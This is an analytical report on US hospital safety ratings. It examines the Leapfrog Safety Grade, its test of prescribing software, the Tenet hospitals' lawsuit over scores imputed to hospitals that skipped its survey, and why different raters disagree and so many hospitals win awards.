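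Leapfrog verifies some answers on site, but it is easier for an inspector to confirm that a written procedure exists than that staff follow it. Leapfrog's hand hygiene measure, for example, scores hospitals on their monitoring, training and equipment, but not on how often staff wash their hands.

*Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality*, a more recent study, found that hospitals with better grades also had more satisfied patients in a national sample. Nurse communication was one of the measures most clearly linked to an A, but it is part of the grade, so some of that agreement is automatic. Hospitals with better grades also scored higher on cleanliness and patients' willingness to recommend them, which Leapfrog doesn't count. However, patients who like their nurses may well rate everything else more generously.

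### A direct test of prescribing software

Leapfrog has a test for prescribing software, so it doesn't have to rely on a hospital's description of its own procedures. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes the test. Hospital staff enter invented patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, into the hospital's own computer system. A clinician then orders drugs for these patients, including some that would be dangerous, and records whether the software gives a warning. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that set off a warning.

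A hospital could try to cheat by making its software warn about everything, so the test includes safe orders that should produce no warning. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings on these orders or take longer than six hours to finish the test. Fewer than 1% are disqualified this way each year. However, hospital staff record the results themselves.

Hospitals' average score on Leapfrog's test of medication-ordering software rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, while the number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 to 1,812. In 2018 the software caught 98.4% of orders that conflicted with a patient's allergy but only 33.2% of orders that were wrong for the patient's diagnosis. The choice of supplier explained only about 10% of the variation in scores, so choosing a particular supplier doesn't guarantee a high score. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication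 knowledge base product*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) used the test to compare a drug-alert product as designed with the versions that hospitals had set up.

The test also seems to be a better guide to actual harm than the safe-practices score. Classen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which each 5% increase in score went with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions. That is a correlation, and hospitals with good software may also have more careful pharmacists. Classen's team included a Leapfrog employee and researchers from the institutions that designed the test, so it would be good for outsiders to repeat the work.

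The test has also produced the best evidence that publishing a result changes what hospitals do. In 2017 Leapfrog started to label hospitals that scored at least 50% "Full Demonstration of Safety Standards" and gave those between 30% and 50% the weaker label "Substantial Demonstration". A hospital that scores 49% is much like one that scores 51%, so comparing hospitals just below the cut-off with those just above it, a method called regression discontinuity, is almost like assigning the labels at random.

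*Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (Holmgren and Bates, 2021) covered 1,183 hospitals. Hospitals that just missed the top label improved by 8.4 percentage points more over the next year than those that just earned it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 16.8 points, so the true effect could be large or close to nothing. A simpler model gave 4.7 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 7.9, and 57 of 60 versions of the analysis produced a statistically significant result.

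Regression to the mean can't easily explain the extra improvement, because the hospitals on either side of the cut-off had nearly the same scores to begin with. Holmgren and Bates also found no sign that hospitals improved by adding needless warnings. The extra improvement came from basic warnings, such as those for allergies, which a hospital can probably switch on within a year. The estimate for more complicated warnings was too imprecise to show whether the label had any effect.

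Both groups of hospitals saw their percentage scores, so the label itself seems to have made the difference. Managers may have worried about public opinion or just disliked the weaker label. The prescribing measure now makes up 6.1% of the Safety Grade. It is unusually easy to improve because a hospital controls its own software. Preventing infections takes the cooperation of hundreds of staff, so a bad letter grade might have a much smaller effect there.

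### Has the grade saved lives?

Leapfrog claims credit for more than better software. Its 2019 release, *20 Years After “To Err is Human”*, announced in the headline that its grades "Prove Transparency Can Save Lives". The release cited an analysis that Leapfrog had commissioned from researchers at Johns Hopkins University.

In the first version of that analysis, *Lives Lost, Lives Saved*, Austin and Derk (2016) estimated that 206,021 patients a year died avoidably in US hospitals, and that 33,459 of them would have lived if every hospital had been as safe as those with an A. They put avoidable deaths at 5.13 per 1,000 admissions in A hospitals and 7.68 in hospitals with a D or F. With one exception, they multiplied the rate of each harm, such as a fall or an infection, by a published estimate of how often that harm is fatal, rather than counting deaths at these hospitals. All the harms were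 among those used to calculate the Safety Grade, so A hospitals were almost bound to look safer.

Most of the estimated deaths come from an assumption about intensive-care staffing. Austin and Derk assumed that 12% of intensive-care patients die at hospitals that do nothing to meet Leapfrog's staffing standard, and 8.4% at hospitals that fully meet it. For A hospitals, this produced an excess death rate of 1.91% among intensive-care patients, who made up 20% of admissions. That works out to 3.82 deaths per 1,000 admissions (0.0191 × 0.20 × 1,000), about three-quarters of the estimated total of 5.13. For D and F hospitals, the same calculation gives 6.16 of an estimated total of 7.68. Staffing therefore accounts for 2.34 of the 2.55 deaths per 1,000 admissions that separate A hospitals from D and F hospitals, and Austin and Derk inferred those deaths from what hospitals reported about their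 staffing.

Austin and Derk's 2019 update lowered their estimate to 161,250 avoidable deaths, according to *Avoidable Hospital Deaths Dip to 161K, Leapfrog Study Finds* (Porter, 2019). Leapfrog partly credited better intensive-care staffing. If the researchers kept the same method, their estimate would have fallen whenever more hospitals reported hiring intensivists, whether or not fewer patients died. *Many lives could be saved if all hospitals had grade A rating* (Medical Xpress, 2019) reports that the estimated number of lives A-level care would save rose to more than 50,000, because estimated deaths at A hospitals had dropped to 3.24 per 1,000 admissions. Leapfrog still used the 50,000 figure in its response to the Florida lawsuit (Leapfrog Group, 2025).

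Recorded infections are better evidence than estimated deaths. Particle News (2026), summarising Leapfrog's spring 2026 announcement, reports that bloodstream infections from central lines have fallen by 50% since fall 2022, and urinary infections from catheters by 45%. But some of the fall may be a return to normal. Leapfrog's infection data are usually at least several months old, so the 2022 figures probably came from the Covid-19 pandemic, when such infections had risen in many hospitals.

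Medicare also cuts payments to hospitals with high rates of some of the same infections. A hospital that reduces these infections may be trying to avoid the penalty, improve its grade or protect its patients, and national trends don't show which. Changes in prescribing software are also hard to attribute to Leapfrog, because the US government spent more than $30 billion on moving hospitals to electronic records, as Holmgren and Bates note.

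The number of A grades alone can't show whether hospitals have become safer. *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital* (Castro, 2026) reports that 900 of 2,366 graded hospitals got an A in fall 2026. That is 38%, up from 32% in spring 2019, but Leapfrog has since stopped grading hospitals that skip its survey, and it measures each hospital against a moving average. Results can also swing in states with few hospitals. Montana's share of A hospitals fell from 44.4% to 22.2% in six months, which would happen if two of nine hospitals lost their A.

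None of these studies separates the effect of the letter grade from Medicare's penalties and the general trend. Researchers could try to do so by comparing hospitals that just missed an A with those that just got one, as Holmgren and Bates did for the prescribing labels. The Florida ruling may allow another test. Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) explains that, after the ruling, Leapfrog withheld grades from 450 hospitals that had skipped its last two surveys. Medicare still collects data on these hospitals' infections and can still penalise them. If the grade had been putting pressure on them, their infection rates should now improve more slowly relative to those of hospitals that still get a grade. The test would probably understate the grade's effect on other hospitals, since managers who ignored the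 survey may not have cared much about the grade.

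## How may a rater grade an organisation that declines to take part?

Before spring 2026, Leapfrog graded hundreds of hospitals that hadn't answered its survey, so it had to choose scores for practices they hadn't described, such as how they staffed their intensive-care units. From fall 2024 it gave these hospitals very low scores on four measures, and in March 2026 a federal judge ruled that this was unfair and deceptive. Economic theory gives some support for inferring that an organisation that doesn't answer performs poorly, but much less for assuming that it performs as badly as possible.

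### Why silence might be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers might reveal their quality even if no law required it. Suppose five hospitals have true safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each hospital knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Patients know the five scores but not which hospital has which, so they assume that any hospital withholding its score has the average score of all the hospitals withholding theirs.

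Five hospitals score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and patients know these scores but not which hospital earned which. If all five stay silent, patients treat each one as a 60. The hospitals at 80 and 100 can do better by publishing their scores. The remaining three average 40, so the hospital at 60 publishes too. The last two average 30, so the hospital at 40 also publishes. Only the worst hospital has nothing to gain, and patients can work out its score anyway. Economists call this unravelling. If it always ran to the end, a rater could correctly give every silent organisation the lowest score.

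Unravelling stops early if answering is burdensome. Suppose that, for each hospital, answering is as bad as losing 25 points. At first only the hospital at 100 publishes, because 100 − 25 = 75 is better than the average of 60, while the hospital at 80 would be left with 55. The silent average then falls to 50, so the hospital at 80 publishes as well. The average falls to 40, and the process ends there because the hospital at 60 would be left with only 35. Three of the five stay silent, and a rater that scored them all at 20 would be wrong about two of them. The burden can be considerable. Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, testified in the Florida lawsuit that its survey takes two weeks of staff time, according to the order of the Southern District of Florida (2026).

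Unravelling also fails if patients don't notice that a hospital is silent. If they keep assuming that every silent hospital scores 60, the hospitals that score 20 and 40 do better by staying silent. A hospital's absence from a list is easy to miss, which is one reason for a rater to mark it prominently.

An organisation may also distrust the measure. A hospital with a true score of 80 will stay silent if it expects to score 30 on the survey, perhaps because the survey gives credit for procedures that its doctors consider useless. Distrust of the measure was part of the reason Penn Medicine withdrew from the US News rankings. Good organisations can therefore stay silent as well as bad ones, as happened among the health insurers in Dranove and Jin's review.

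### Rules for missing answers

A rater can leave out an organisation that declines to take part, grade it on public data alone, assume that it is average, or give it the lowest score. The choice can matter more than anything the organisation does. Suppose a hospital scores 60 out of 100 on everything in the public data, and the rater uses the weights in the Florida order, under which public data normally supply 65% of the grade and the survey 35%. Answering the survey would give the hospital a grade of 67 (0.65 × 60 + 0.35 × 80) if it scored 80 on the questions, and 53 if it scored 40.

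When a hospital skipped the survey, Leapfrog filled in four of the seven survey measures and dropped the other three. It spread the weight of the dropped measures over the rest of that half of the grade, so the four filled-in measures counted for 31% of the grade and public data for 69%. The table assumes an average hospital score of 90 on the four measures and a lowest score of 15, both close to the real figures. A score of 65 to 75 earns a B, 55 to 65 a C and 45 to 55 a D.

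| Rule for a silent hospital | Published result | Change if it answers and scores 80 | Change if it answers and scores 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | No grade | Gets a B | Gets a D |
| Public data only | 60 (C) | +7 | −7 |
| Assume the average | 69 (B) | −2 | −16 |
| Assume the lowest score | 46 (D) | +21 | +7 |

If a rater gives hospitals that don't respond an average score, even a fairly good hospital has no incentive to respond, because it can benefit from the results of better ones without doing so. Grading on public data rewards good hospitals for responding and gives bad ones a reason not to. Leaving non-responding hospitals out has a similar effect if readers ignore the missing grades, since a hospital that expects a D would rather have no grade.

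Only the lowest-score rule gives both hospitals a reason to answer. But under this rule, a hospital that deserves a B gets a D if it does not answer, and patients cannot tell that D from one a hospital earned.

CDP reserves the grade F for companies that decline its request or send too little information to score. Those that answer fully enough get a D− or better. CDP explains that an F doesn't mean the company has failed as an environmental steward, but an investor who hasn't read that explanation and sees the F beside a competitor's B may easily take it for a verdict on the company's emissions. The label "Declined to answer" would be more accurate, though it would probably put less pressure on the company.

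### Leapfrog's new rule

Until 2024, if a hospital had no recent answers on computerised prescribing, bar-code checks or hand hygiene, Leapfrog gave it the mean score of similar hospitals. Leapfrog was already stricter on intensive-care staffing, where it gave the lowest category to a hospital that had intensive-care beds but gave no answers. In 2013 the experts who had helped design the grade described their approach as having "no penalties for missing data".

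By 2024 Leapfrog thought that hospitals that did not answer its survey were benefiting unfairly from the good results of those that did. Donald Middlebrooks, the judge in the Florida case, called this "an understandable issue", and the table above shows why. Under the new rule, a hospital without recent answers got 15 out of 100 for prescribing, 25 for bar-code checks, 15 for hand hygiene and 5 for intensive-care staffing. Leapfrog also stopped using answers more than two rounds of grades old, having previously gone back four or five rounds.

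Each of these scores was the lowest any participating hospital had received on that measure. They add up to 60 out of 400, though no participating hospital had scored lowest on all four measures. The average participating hospital scored 362.

The five hospitals that later sued belong to Tenet Healthcare, a for-profit chain, and had stopped answering the survey during the Covid-19 pandemic. Their grades went from three Cs and two Ds in spring 2024 to three Fs and two Ds that fall, after the change. The order is inconsistent about whether Good Samaritan Medical Center or West Boca Medical Center received the third F.

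Internal emails leave little doubt that Leapfrog wanted to push hospitals into answering its survey. Binder wrote that giving them the lowest score would be "a major incentive to report to the survey". Patrick Romano, a member of Leapfrog's expert panel, called the plan a "backdoor approach to penalizing nonparticipation". He worked at the University of California, Davis, whose hospital had received a D after skipping the survey. Neither the panel nor Leapfrog's board voted on the change.

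The new rule probably persuaded some hospitals. Participation rose from 73% to 79% after the change, and the Davis hospital returned to the survey after pressure from others in its university system. But participation had been 64% in 2023, so it seems to have been growing before the change.

### The Tenet hospitals' lawsuit

The hospitals sued on 30 April 2025 under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer-protection law. In *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder on Hospital Safety Grade*, Binder (2025) called the suit frivolous and accused the hospitals of trying to suppress information that patients needed. The hospitals first sought damages and an injunction, but dropped the damages claim in August. Middlebrooks heard the case without a jury over five days in January 2026.

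The hospitals had to show that Leapfrog's practice was unfair or deceptive and that it injured consumers. When Middlebrooks declined to decide the case without a trial, he suggested that a claim of unfairness might require proof of past harm. The same day, the federal appeals court above him ruled in *FTC v. Corpay* that likely harm was enough for an injunction. Gibson Dunn (2026), the hospitals' law firm, considers the ruling important to the outcome, although Middlebrooks later found both past and likely harm.

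Middlebrooks found that the new rule had no scientific basis. Leapfrog argued that hospitals skip the survey to hide poor safety, which is essentially Grossman and Milgrom's argument. But neither Leapfrog nor its expert had checked whether hospitals that skipped it did worse on the measures in question. Middlebrooks thought the work of answering was enough to explain why hospitals declined. He accepted that imputation can be sound, but a Leapfrog manager had described these scores as "mathematically arbitrary".

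When the five hospitals last answered the survey, in 2021, they scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures. Those answers were three years old by fall 2024 and came from the hospitals themselves, so they don't prove that standards were still high. They are still better evidence than numbers that Leapfrog chose without any data from the hospitals. Leapfrog could have tested its theory that not answering is a bad sign by looking at hospitals that began answering after the change. First scores far below those of regular participants would have supported the theory.

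Middlebrooks was less sure how much the rule had affected the grades. Leapfrog's expert, Mark Rule, removed the four assigned scores, spread their weight over the remaining data and found that the hospitals' results stayed poor. The hospitals' expert, the economist Sean Nicholson, gave the hospitals the average score on all seven missing measures and reached a different conclusion. Each method suits the side that proposed it, since Leapfrog's relies on public data that count against the hospitals and the hospitals' assumes that they are as good as the average participant.

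Middlebrooks found no "dispositive answer" in the evidence, but he leaned towards the hospitals. Their grades had fallen after the change, and Leapfrog's emails suggested that it had expected this. He also noted that these hospitals would have gone ungraded without the assigned scores, because a hospital that skips the survey lacks seven measures and Leapfrog's own limit is six.

His statement that the rule made a passing grade "almost impossible" seems too strong, because two hospitals with the assigned scores got an A in spring 2025, according to an email from a Leapfrog adviser. But 902 hospitals that answered the survey also got an A, and none that answered got an F.

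The Leapfrog Group points out that all five hospitals were well below the national average in patients' reports of communication with staff. Delray Medical Center was also significantly worse than average on bloodstream infections, infections after colon surgery and sepsis after surgery. These figures come from Medicare and do not depend on the disputed rule. If the hospitals are as unsafe as Leapfrog believes, patients may have lost a useful warning. Middlebrooks held that this would not settle the case, because a grade can be roughly right and still mislead people about what it is based on.

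**Deception.** Leapfrog's website told readers that the grade reflected "how well a hospital does on safety", not whether the hospital had completed the survey. It also described the method as peer-reviewed, which Middlebrooks found untrue. Leapfrog disclosed the assigned scores in a footnote, but an expert for the hospitals testified that it took 23 clicks to reach. Only about 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the document that explained the method. Leapfrog also bought Google advertisements that showed the grades to local people who searched for these hospitals.

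**Unfairness and harm.** Middlebrooks found that Leapfrog used the threat of a bad grade to coerce hospitals into answering its survey. He wrote that patients couldn't reasonably avoid the resulting harm because they were unlikely to discover how Leapfrog had calculated the grade. One man with an open finger fracture left West Boca against medical advice after his daughter saw the hospital's grade. Leapfrog argued that higher participation improves safety, but Middlebrooks found no evidence that the penalty had done so.

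The best evidence that the grades drove patients away comes from comparing walk-in patients with those who came by ambulance, who usually don't choose their hospital. At West Boca, emergency walk-ins fell by about 15% from 2024 to 2025, while ambulance arrivals fell by 3%. At Delray, walk-ins fell by 7% or 8% and ambulance arrivals rose by about 6%. This comparison is similar to Pope's of planned and emergency patients, but much less careful. The figures come from the hospitals' own chief executives, and the lawsuit also drew attention to the grades.

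Leapfrog sells its data to insurers and others, under contracts that in 2022 ranged from $7,500 to $252,607. An internal document linked higher participation to Leapfrog's ability to defend its prices. WPTV's *Judge rules Leapfrog Group used unfair tactics in grading hospitals* quotes an email in which Romano wrote that the data "are not valuable if participation is low". Middlebrooks did not object to selling data, but he concluded that Leapfrog appeared to have put revenue ahead of accurate grades. The evidence shows that Leapfrog had a financial motive. It is harder to say how much that motive mattered, because a group that wants hospitals to be open about safety would also want more of them to take part.

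### What the judge ordered

Middlebrooks ruled for the hospitals on 6 March 2026. He ordered Leapfrog to stop grading the five hospitals under its current method or any similar one that does any of the following:

- fills in values because a hospital has not provided data
- uses different values or weights for hospitals that do not participate
- otherwise lowers a hospital's grade because it has not provided data

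Middlebrooks gave Leapfrog five business days from judgment to withdraw the hospitals' grades for fall 2024, spring 2025 and fall 2025 from its websites and stop promoting them. Within 30 days, Leapfrog had to tell everyone who had paid to license those rounds of grades that the court had found the five hospitals' grades deceptive and unfair. It also had to repeat this correction in contracts and advertising for the next round of paid licences in five local postcodes. The hospitals had asked for six rounds, which Middlebrooks thought excessive. He also barred Leapfrog from trying to get around the order.

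The order covers only these five hospitals, as Bloomberg Law's *Leapfrog Barred from Grading Five Florida Hospitals* (2026) clarified in a correction. For them, it bars much more than the 2024 rule. Leapfrog can't go back to assuming the average, because that also fills in missing values. It can't simply drop the survey questions for hospitals that don't respond, because the remaining measures would then have different weights. A grade that used only public data, with the same weights for every hospital, would probably comply.

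### Leapfrog's free-speech defence

Leapfrog argues that its grades are opinions protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. According to WUSF's *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades* (2026), Leapfrog says in its appeal brief that the grades are its judgement about safety, not "irrefutable, objective scientific fact". It also accuses the hospitals of using a consumer-protection law to silence criticism. Even if the court treats the grades as statements of fact, Leapfrog argues, the hospitals had to prove that it published them with reckless disregard for the truth. US courts apply that demanding test when public figures sue for libel.

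This defence has considerable merit. Nobody can prove that the weights in a composite score are correct, so a judge who may strike down a rating for lacking a scientific basis could strike down almost any composite score. A rater may also sincerely believe that a hospital deserves a low mark simply for refusing to answer questions about safety, and critics of all kinds mark down secrecy. Organisations with bad ratings have the most reason to sue, and often have far more money than the rater. The hospitals later asked the court to make Leapfrog pay $10.5 million of their legal costs, which Leapfrog called a "financial death sentence", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tenet system asks court to make Leapfrog pay $10.5M in legal fees*.

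Binder (2026) warned in *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder on the Tenet Healthcare* that the ruling puts ratings "from Amazon to Experian to Moody's to Yelp" at risk. Large news organisations have backed Leapfrog in the appeal, according to Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute*. People who work on hospital safety are more divided. Some fully support Leapfrog, while others want it to do better (STAT, 2026).

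The defence is weaker for what Leapfrog told the public about its method. Whether a hospital deserves a low mark for skipping the survey is a matter of opinion, but whether the method was peer-reviewed and whether skipping the survey affects the grade are matters of fact. An appeals court could therefore let Leapfrog mark down hospitals that skip the survey, as long as it says so plainly beside the grade. But Middlebrooks wrote that even a score of zero would mislead people, and his order bars filled-in scores for the five hospitals however clearly Leapfrog explains them. That ban seems the hardest part of the order to defend on free-speech grounds.

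### Where the case stands

In June 2026, Middlebrooks almost certainly denied Leapfrog's request that he amend his judgment or hold a new trial. Some reports, including WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades*, state that Leapfrog lost an appeal that month. That can't be right, because Middlebrooks issued the June decision himself, and appeals from his rulings go to a higher court, the Eleventh Circuit. WUSF later described what he denied as a request to reconsider. Leapfrog had filed a notice of appeal on 30 April as a precaution while its request was pending, according to the notice attached to the Eleventh Circuit's *Civil Docketing Notice* (2026). Middlebrooks also postponed the question of legal costs until the appeals are over.

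Leapfrog filed its opening brief with the Eleventh Circuit on 10 September. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the hospitals until 13 November to respond and Leapfrog until 18 December to reply, so a decision is unlikely before 2027. Until then, the ruling is a single trial judge's reading of state law, and other courts are free to disagree with it.

Leapfrog has nevertheless changed its practice across the country. It left roughly 450 hospitals ungraded in spring 2026, only eight of them in Florida, including the five that sued. The absence of those 450 hospitals probably explains most of the change in the national results. Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group releases Hospital Safety Grades, defying Tenet Healthcare legal threat* reports 908 As in spring 2025. A year later there were 917, while the share of Ds had fallen from 7% to about 2%.

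In November 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought a separate suit against Leapfrog and Binder in state court (LaPointe, 2026, *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over 'bogus' hospital grades*). He accuses them of misleading patients about how experts had reviewed the grades. According to his complaint, Leapfrog adopted the 2024 rule while facing a revenue shortfall of about $540,000 (FOX 13, *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*). The complaint also describes a hospital whose hand-hygiene score fell from 100 to 15 under the rule. No court has yet tested these allegations. The complaint covers at least seven Florida hospitals, so a win for the state could extend the limits on Leapfrog beyond the five that Tenet owns.

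## Why do hospital ratings disagree, and why do so many hospitals win awards?

A patient who checks one rater's grade for a hospital against the others will often find that they disagree. In 2015 J. Matthew Austin, the Johns Hopkins researcher who later estimated avoidable deaths for Leapfrog, and several colleagues compared four national ratings in the journal *Health Affairs*. They used the 2012-13 results from US News, Leapfrog, the magazine Consumer Reports and Healthgrades, a company that also names "America's 100 Best" hospitals.

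Of the 844 hospitals that at least one of the four raters called high performers, two raters agreed on only 85, three raters agreed on three, and all four agreed on none, according to NEJM Journal Watch. HealthExec reports that 27 hospitals were high performers for one rater and low performers for another.

The overlap is small partly because Healthgrades' list had only 100 places, and The Hospitalist reports that just 83 hospitals had a rating from all four. Most of the 844 therefore could not have received a top rating from all four. These limits do not explain the 27 outright contradictions as easily.

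### How far apart are the ratings?

*Hospital Rating Organizations' Quality and Patient Safety Scores* (Badr, Nahle and colleagues, 2024) compared Leapfrog's grades with Medicare's stars at 2,384 general hospitals in 2023, treating an A as five stars, a B as four, and so on. On that scale, the two ratings differed for 70% of hospitals and were at least two levels apart for 25%. Leapfrog gave an A to 87 hospitals that had only one or two stars.

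Some of this disagreement comes from where the raters set their cutoffs. Leapfrog gave an A to 29% of these hospitals, while Medicare gave five stars to 14%, so many hospitals had to have an A without five stars. The table uses the study's counts to show what would have happened if each rater had given out as many of each grade as it actually did, but both had ranked the hospitals in the same order or assigned the grades at random.

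| | Different result | Two or more levels apart |
|---|---|---|
| Identical order | 57% | 0.5% |
| Actual ratings | 70% | 25% |
| Random grades | 76% | 35% |

The 70% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because more than half of the hospitals would have got different grades even if both raters had ranked them in the same order. But the raters did not come close to agreeing on the order, since gaps of two or more levels occurred at a rate much nearer to what random grades would produce than to what identical rankings would.

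Raters agree more about the very best and worst hospitals. One November, Leapfrog gave 23 hospitals an F, and none of them had more than three Medicare stars, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Star ratings of Leapfrog's 34 straight-'A' and 'F' hospitals*. But Leapfrog takes many of its measures from Medicare, so the two ratings are not independent.

### Why one hospital gets different results

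KFF Health News' *Hospital Ratings Are In The Eye Of The Beholder* describes the conflicting ratings of St. Mary Mercy Livonia, a hospital in Michigan. Leapfrog gave it an A, and Healthgrades named it one of the 50 best hospitals. But it was not on US News's 2012 list or that of the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits hospitals. Consumer Reports gave it 47 out of 100 for safety, and Medicare was cutting its payments slightly under a programme that rewards quality.

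The raters disagreed partly because they had different purposes. US News's specialty rankings focused on difficult cases and relied heavily on reputation, so St. Mary's absence from them was not evidence that it treated ordinary patients badly.

Leapfrog and Consumer Reports both claimed to rate safety, so their ratings differed because of the measures they chose, not their purpose. Consumer Reports marked St. Mary down for readmissions, poor communication and unnecessary scans, while Leapfrog relied on infections, other harms and its own survey.

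When Medicare launched Hospital Compare, its public website on hospital quality, in 2005, the site showed how often hospitals gave the recommended treatments for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. US News was then scoring hospitals on reputation, deaths, staffing and technology. In 2007, *Conflicting Measures of Hospital Quality*, by Halasyamani and Davis, found that the two frequently disagreed. Their different measures help explain why, since a hospital with a strong reputation and the latest scanners can still fail to give a heart patient aspirin.

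Raters can also disagree when they use the same measures, because they weight them differently. Pollock, Ubl and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings With Random Measure Weights*, took the 45 measures behind Medicare's stars and recalculated the scores of 2,700 hospitals with 100,000 random sets of weights. Nearly half of the hospitals (47.7%) reached the top tenth at least once, but only 9% did so in at least half of the simulations. No hospital was in the top tenth on more than 20 of the 45 measures, and the typical hospital was in it on three. Because no hospital excelled on most measures, the choice of weights strongly affects which hospitals rank highest. But changing the weights did not make poorly rated hospitals consistent top performers, since none with one or two stars reached the top tenth in at least half of the simulations.

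*Choosing the best hospital* (2008) compared five websites' ratings of local hospitals for four diagnoses. The sites disagreed about every diagnosis, even when they used the same measure, such as deaths, because they defined the patient groups differently and covered different periods. According to HAI Controversies' *More on Public Reporting* (2009), the comparison covered nine Boston-area hospitals, some of which got the top rating from one site and the bottom rating from another for the same condition.

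Nine hospitals is a small sample, but Badr and colleagues found the same problem nationally. US News and Healthgrades rated heart-attack survival differently at 47% of hospitals, and by two or more levels at 31%. Leapfrog and Healthgrades also disagreed about which hospitals had left surgical objects inside patients, which should be easier to agree on because it only requires counting cases. Leapfrog recorded such a case at 198 hospitals and Healthgrades at 444, but only 164 hospitals were on both lists.

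A cut-off can also put hospitals with nearly equal scores in different categories. KFF Health News reports that 583 hospitals missed the Joint Commission's "top performer" list because they fell short on one measure out of 45. Paddock, Adams and Hoces de la Guardia (2014) argue in *Better-than-average and worse-than-average hospitals may not significantly differ from average hospitals* that a hospital in a higher band of Medicare's ratings is not always statistically distinguishable from one in the band below.

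### Have the raters come closer together?

The most famous hospitals now get much better star ratings from Medicare than they once did. In 2016, only one of the 20 hospitals on US News's Honor Roll had five stars (Becker's Hospital Review, *Should we rate hospital ratings?*). By 2025, 15 had five stars, although two had only three (Becker's Hospital Review, *How US News' top hospitals fared with CMS star ratings*, 2025). In 2026, 15 again had five stars and the other five had four. US News increased the weight it gave to outcomes over these years, which may explain some of the change.

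Becker's Hospital Review's *9 takeaways from 3,700+ ranked hospitals* (2026) compared Medicare's five-star hospitals with three other lists: US News's Best Regional Hospitals, *Forbes*'s five-star hospitals, and the honour roll of the Lown Institute, a health care think tank. Only three hospitals appear on all four lists, and another 76 appear on three.

The Medicare and *Forbes* lists overlap most, with 120 hospitals in common (23% of those on either list), partly because *Forbes* scores hospitals entirely on Medicare's measures. The Lown and *Forbes* lists overlap least, with only 16 hospitals in common (4%).

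This is still more overlap than chance would produce. If each rater had picked its hospitals at random, the expected number on all four lists would have been less than one. The raters also tend to leave out the same kinds of hospital. For-profit hospitals make up about 24% of US acute care hospitals but less than 11% of the winners on every list.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from eligibility rules. Hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs hold 50 of Medicare's 384 five-star ratings, but the other three raters exclude them. Differences in values explain more of the disagreement. Lown bases 40% of its score on what it calls equity, which includes charity care and the pay gap between the chief executive and hourly workers. Its winners average 3.70 Medicare stars, close to the 3.81 average for US News's regional winners and well above the national average of 3.16, so Lown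 and US News seem to disagree mainly about what else a good hospital should do.

### Grading the raters

With so many conflicting ratings, a group of specialists in measuring health care quality decided to grade the raters themselves. Karl Bilimoria, a surgeon at Northwestern University, and his colleagues published *Rating the Raters* in *NEJM Catalyst* in 2019. Six evaluators interviewed staff at each rater and judged its work on six criteria, which Advisory Board's *Rating the raters* (2019) lists:

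- importance and impact
- whether the rater keeps improving its method
- the risk of misclassifying hospitals
- scientific acceptability
- transparency
- usability

Each evaluator then gave every rater a letter grade, and the group averaged the grades. An A meant that a rating had little chance of misclassifying a hospital, according to Healthcare Dive. No rater received an A; US News got a B, Medicare's stars a C, Leapfrog a C− and Healthgrades a D+.

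The evaluators found that the raters shared several weaknesses. Most relied on billing records, which contain too little detail to show how sick patients were and often covered only patients aged 65 and over. Raters did not audit hospitals' own reports thoroughly, and they gave little justification for their weights. Their methods pulled small hospitals' results towards the average, so these hospitals could rarely stand out as good or bad. Every rater consulted experts, but none submitted its method to formal peer review.

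Leapfrog and Healthgrades objected strongly. Healthgrades complained that the evaluators had looked only at its overall award and ignored its awards for particular types of care. Binder said that they had mixed up two of Leapfrog's programmes and misdescribed its audits, and that most of them worked for health systems with a history of feuding with raters. The evaluators denied any feud. According to PatientEngagementHIT, Binder also pointed out that the article didn't carry the weight of a traditional peer-reviewed study. The evaluators had themselves criticised others for avoiding peer review.

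In a later rebuttal, The Leapfrog Group (2023) responded to each criticism, and it is right about at least one of them. The evaluators had said Leapfrog doesn't adjust infection rates for differences between hospitals, but it compares each hospital's infections with the number a statistical model predicts. Leapfrog's defence of its survey is less convincing. It checks documents and visits some hospitals, but these checks did not prevent the many perfect scores Smith and Meddings found.

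*Rating the Raters* is also a rating that no law requires, and it has the usual problems. Its authors acknowledged that they had no gold standard to measure raters against and relied on their own experience. Northwestern University's *Hospital ratings systems get low grades from experts* (2019) reports that all six evaluators had worked with at least one rater at some point, and that Bilimoria had been an unpaid adviser to both US News and Medicare, the two rated highest. They disclosed these ties, which are common among people who know enough to judge a rating.

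Bilimoria's way of deciding that some ratings were wrong is a more serious problem. He complained that most physicians would not refer their patients to many of the "top hospitals". US News would be expected to do well by that standard, because its scores still included physicians' opinions. The list of shared weaknesses is more useful than the grades, since readers can check most of the weaknesses themselves.

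### Why so many hospitals win something

Bilimoria estimated that the United States had about 1,000 "top 100" hospitals, depending on whose list one used. This can happen without any rater lowering its standards. If each of k independent awards goes to a share p of hospitals, the share with at least one award is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here (1 − p) is the chance that a hospital misses one award, and (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that it misses all k awards. Suppose each award goes to only 10% of hospitals.

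| Number of awards | Hospitals with at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

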